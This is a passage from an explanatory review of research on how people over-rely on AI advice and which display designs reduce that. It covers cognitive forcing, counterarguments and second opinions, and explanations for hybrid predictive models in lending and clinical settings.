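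In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw its advice, wait for the advice, or request it. These designs, known as cognitive forcing, reduced overreliance compared with simply displaying advice and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so choosing a design by user ratings would have led to more overreliance.

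Asking people for a decision before showing them the model's recommendation can also distort research on explanations. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, researchers asked for an initial decision, usually to see whether people changed their minds. The results may not apply to a bank whose software displays the model's recommendation as soon as an officer opens a file.

**Pointing out unusual cases.** The message about the odd apartment worked because it directed people to the reason the model was likely to fail. Software can similarly flag an applicant whose combination of features is rare in the training data. This check could not have flagged the asthma patients in the pneumonia data, because the problem was their misleading outcomes and not the rarity of their features.

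**Presenting the other side.** In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, people relied somewhat less on wrong advice when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer. But they did slightly better overall when it highlighted only the words supporting the model's answer. The researchers then tried highlighting both sides only when the model was unsure, which produced no significant improvement. *Adjust for Trust* proposes showing supporting explanations when the user's trust is low and counterarguments when it is high. It reports less inappropriate reliance in tests with laypeople and doctors. A hospital using this method would need to estimate each doctor's trust continuously, and high trust is a problem only if the advice is wrong.

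Raees and Papangelis list second opinions as helpful, but Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which a disagreeing second opinion made people rely less on the first system, whether or not that system was right. Relying less on the first system would improve decisions if it is poor but worsen them if it is good.

### What applies to hybrid models

None of these experiments tested explanations of an additive or gated hybrid predictive model. The closest evidence on serial hybrids is a study cited by Mishra and colleagues. It used a concept bottleneck model, the design tested earlier on bird photographs. Seeing the detected concepts increased people's agreement with the model but not their accuracy. Their agreement depended on how well the model performed only when they could correct the concepts themselves. For a hybrid of this kind, letting people change an intermediate value and rerun the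 last model may therefore help more than showing them the value.

In Mishra and colleagues' own experiment, participants saw two separate assessments alongside overall advice, as they might with a hybrid. But the researchers obtained all three through separate requests to the same language model, GPT-5.1, so the overall advice did not depend on the two assessments. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to several assessments on one screen, but it does not test whether they can understand how a hybrid combines its models.

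Developers already build explanations for hybrid models without testing whether they improve decisions. Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, trained ten models on records of 197 surgical patients to predict inadequate pain relief. One was a stacking ensemble, a type of serial hybrid. They added feature attributions and text from a language model to help clinicians. They evaluated the models' accuracy, the reliability of their probabilities and the consistency of the attributions, but left implementation in patient care to later studies.

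Some findings probably still apply to hybrids, because they concern how people respond to advice and not how a model produces it. People may well treat agreement between a hybrid's components as confirmation, which would often be a mistake in an additive hybrid. If a statistical model predicts a rise of 40 units and a neural network adds another 30, the two have not independently predicted a rise, because the network's figure only corrects the statistical model's. A stock manager who sees "+40" and "+30" side by side could easily take them as two independent reasons for a larger order.

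The black boxes in gated hybrids tend to receive the difficult cases, on which they are less accurate than the figure for the whole system suggests. This matters because, as Mishra and colleagues' figures show, an explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice can raise accuracy on easy cases and lower it on hard ones. An officer who is used to seeing correct rules may also put the same trust in an attribution chart for a case that no rule covers.

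A lender could ask officers for their own judgment before showing them the prediction only when the gate sends a case to the black box, which would limit the extra effort to cases the rules don't cover. To test this, the lender could randomly assign officers to see the black box's prediction alone, with its uncertainty, with an explanation, or after giving their own judgment. The test should use past loans with known outcomes, include enough cases where the black box was wrong, and report results separately for cases decided by each component. It would leave out loans the lender refused, so it could measure how well officers detect bad loans among approved applicants, but not how often they would approve good applicants whom the lender had turned away.
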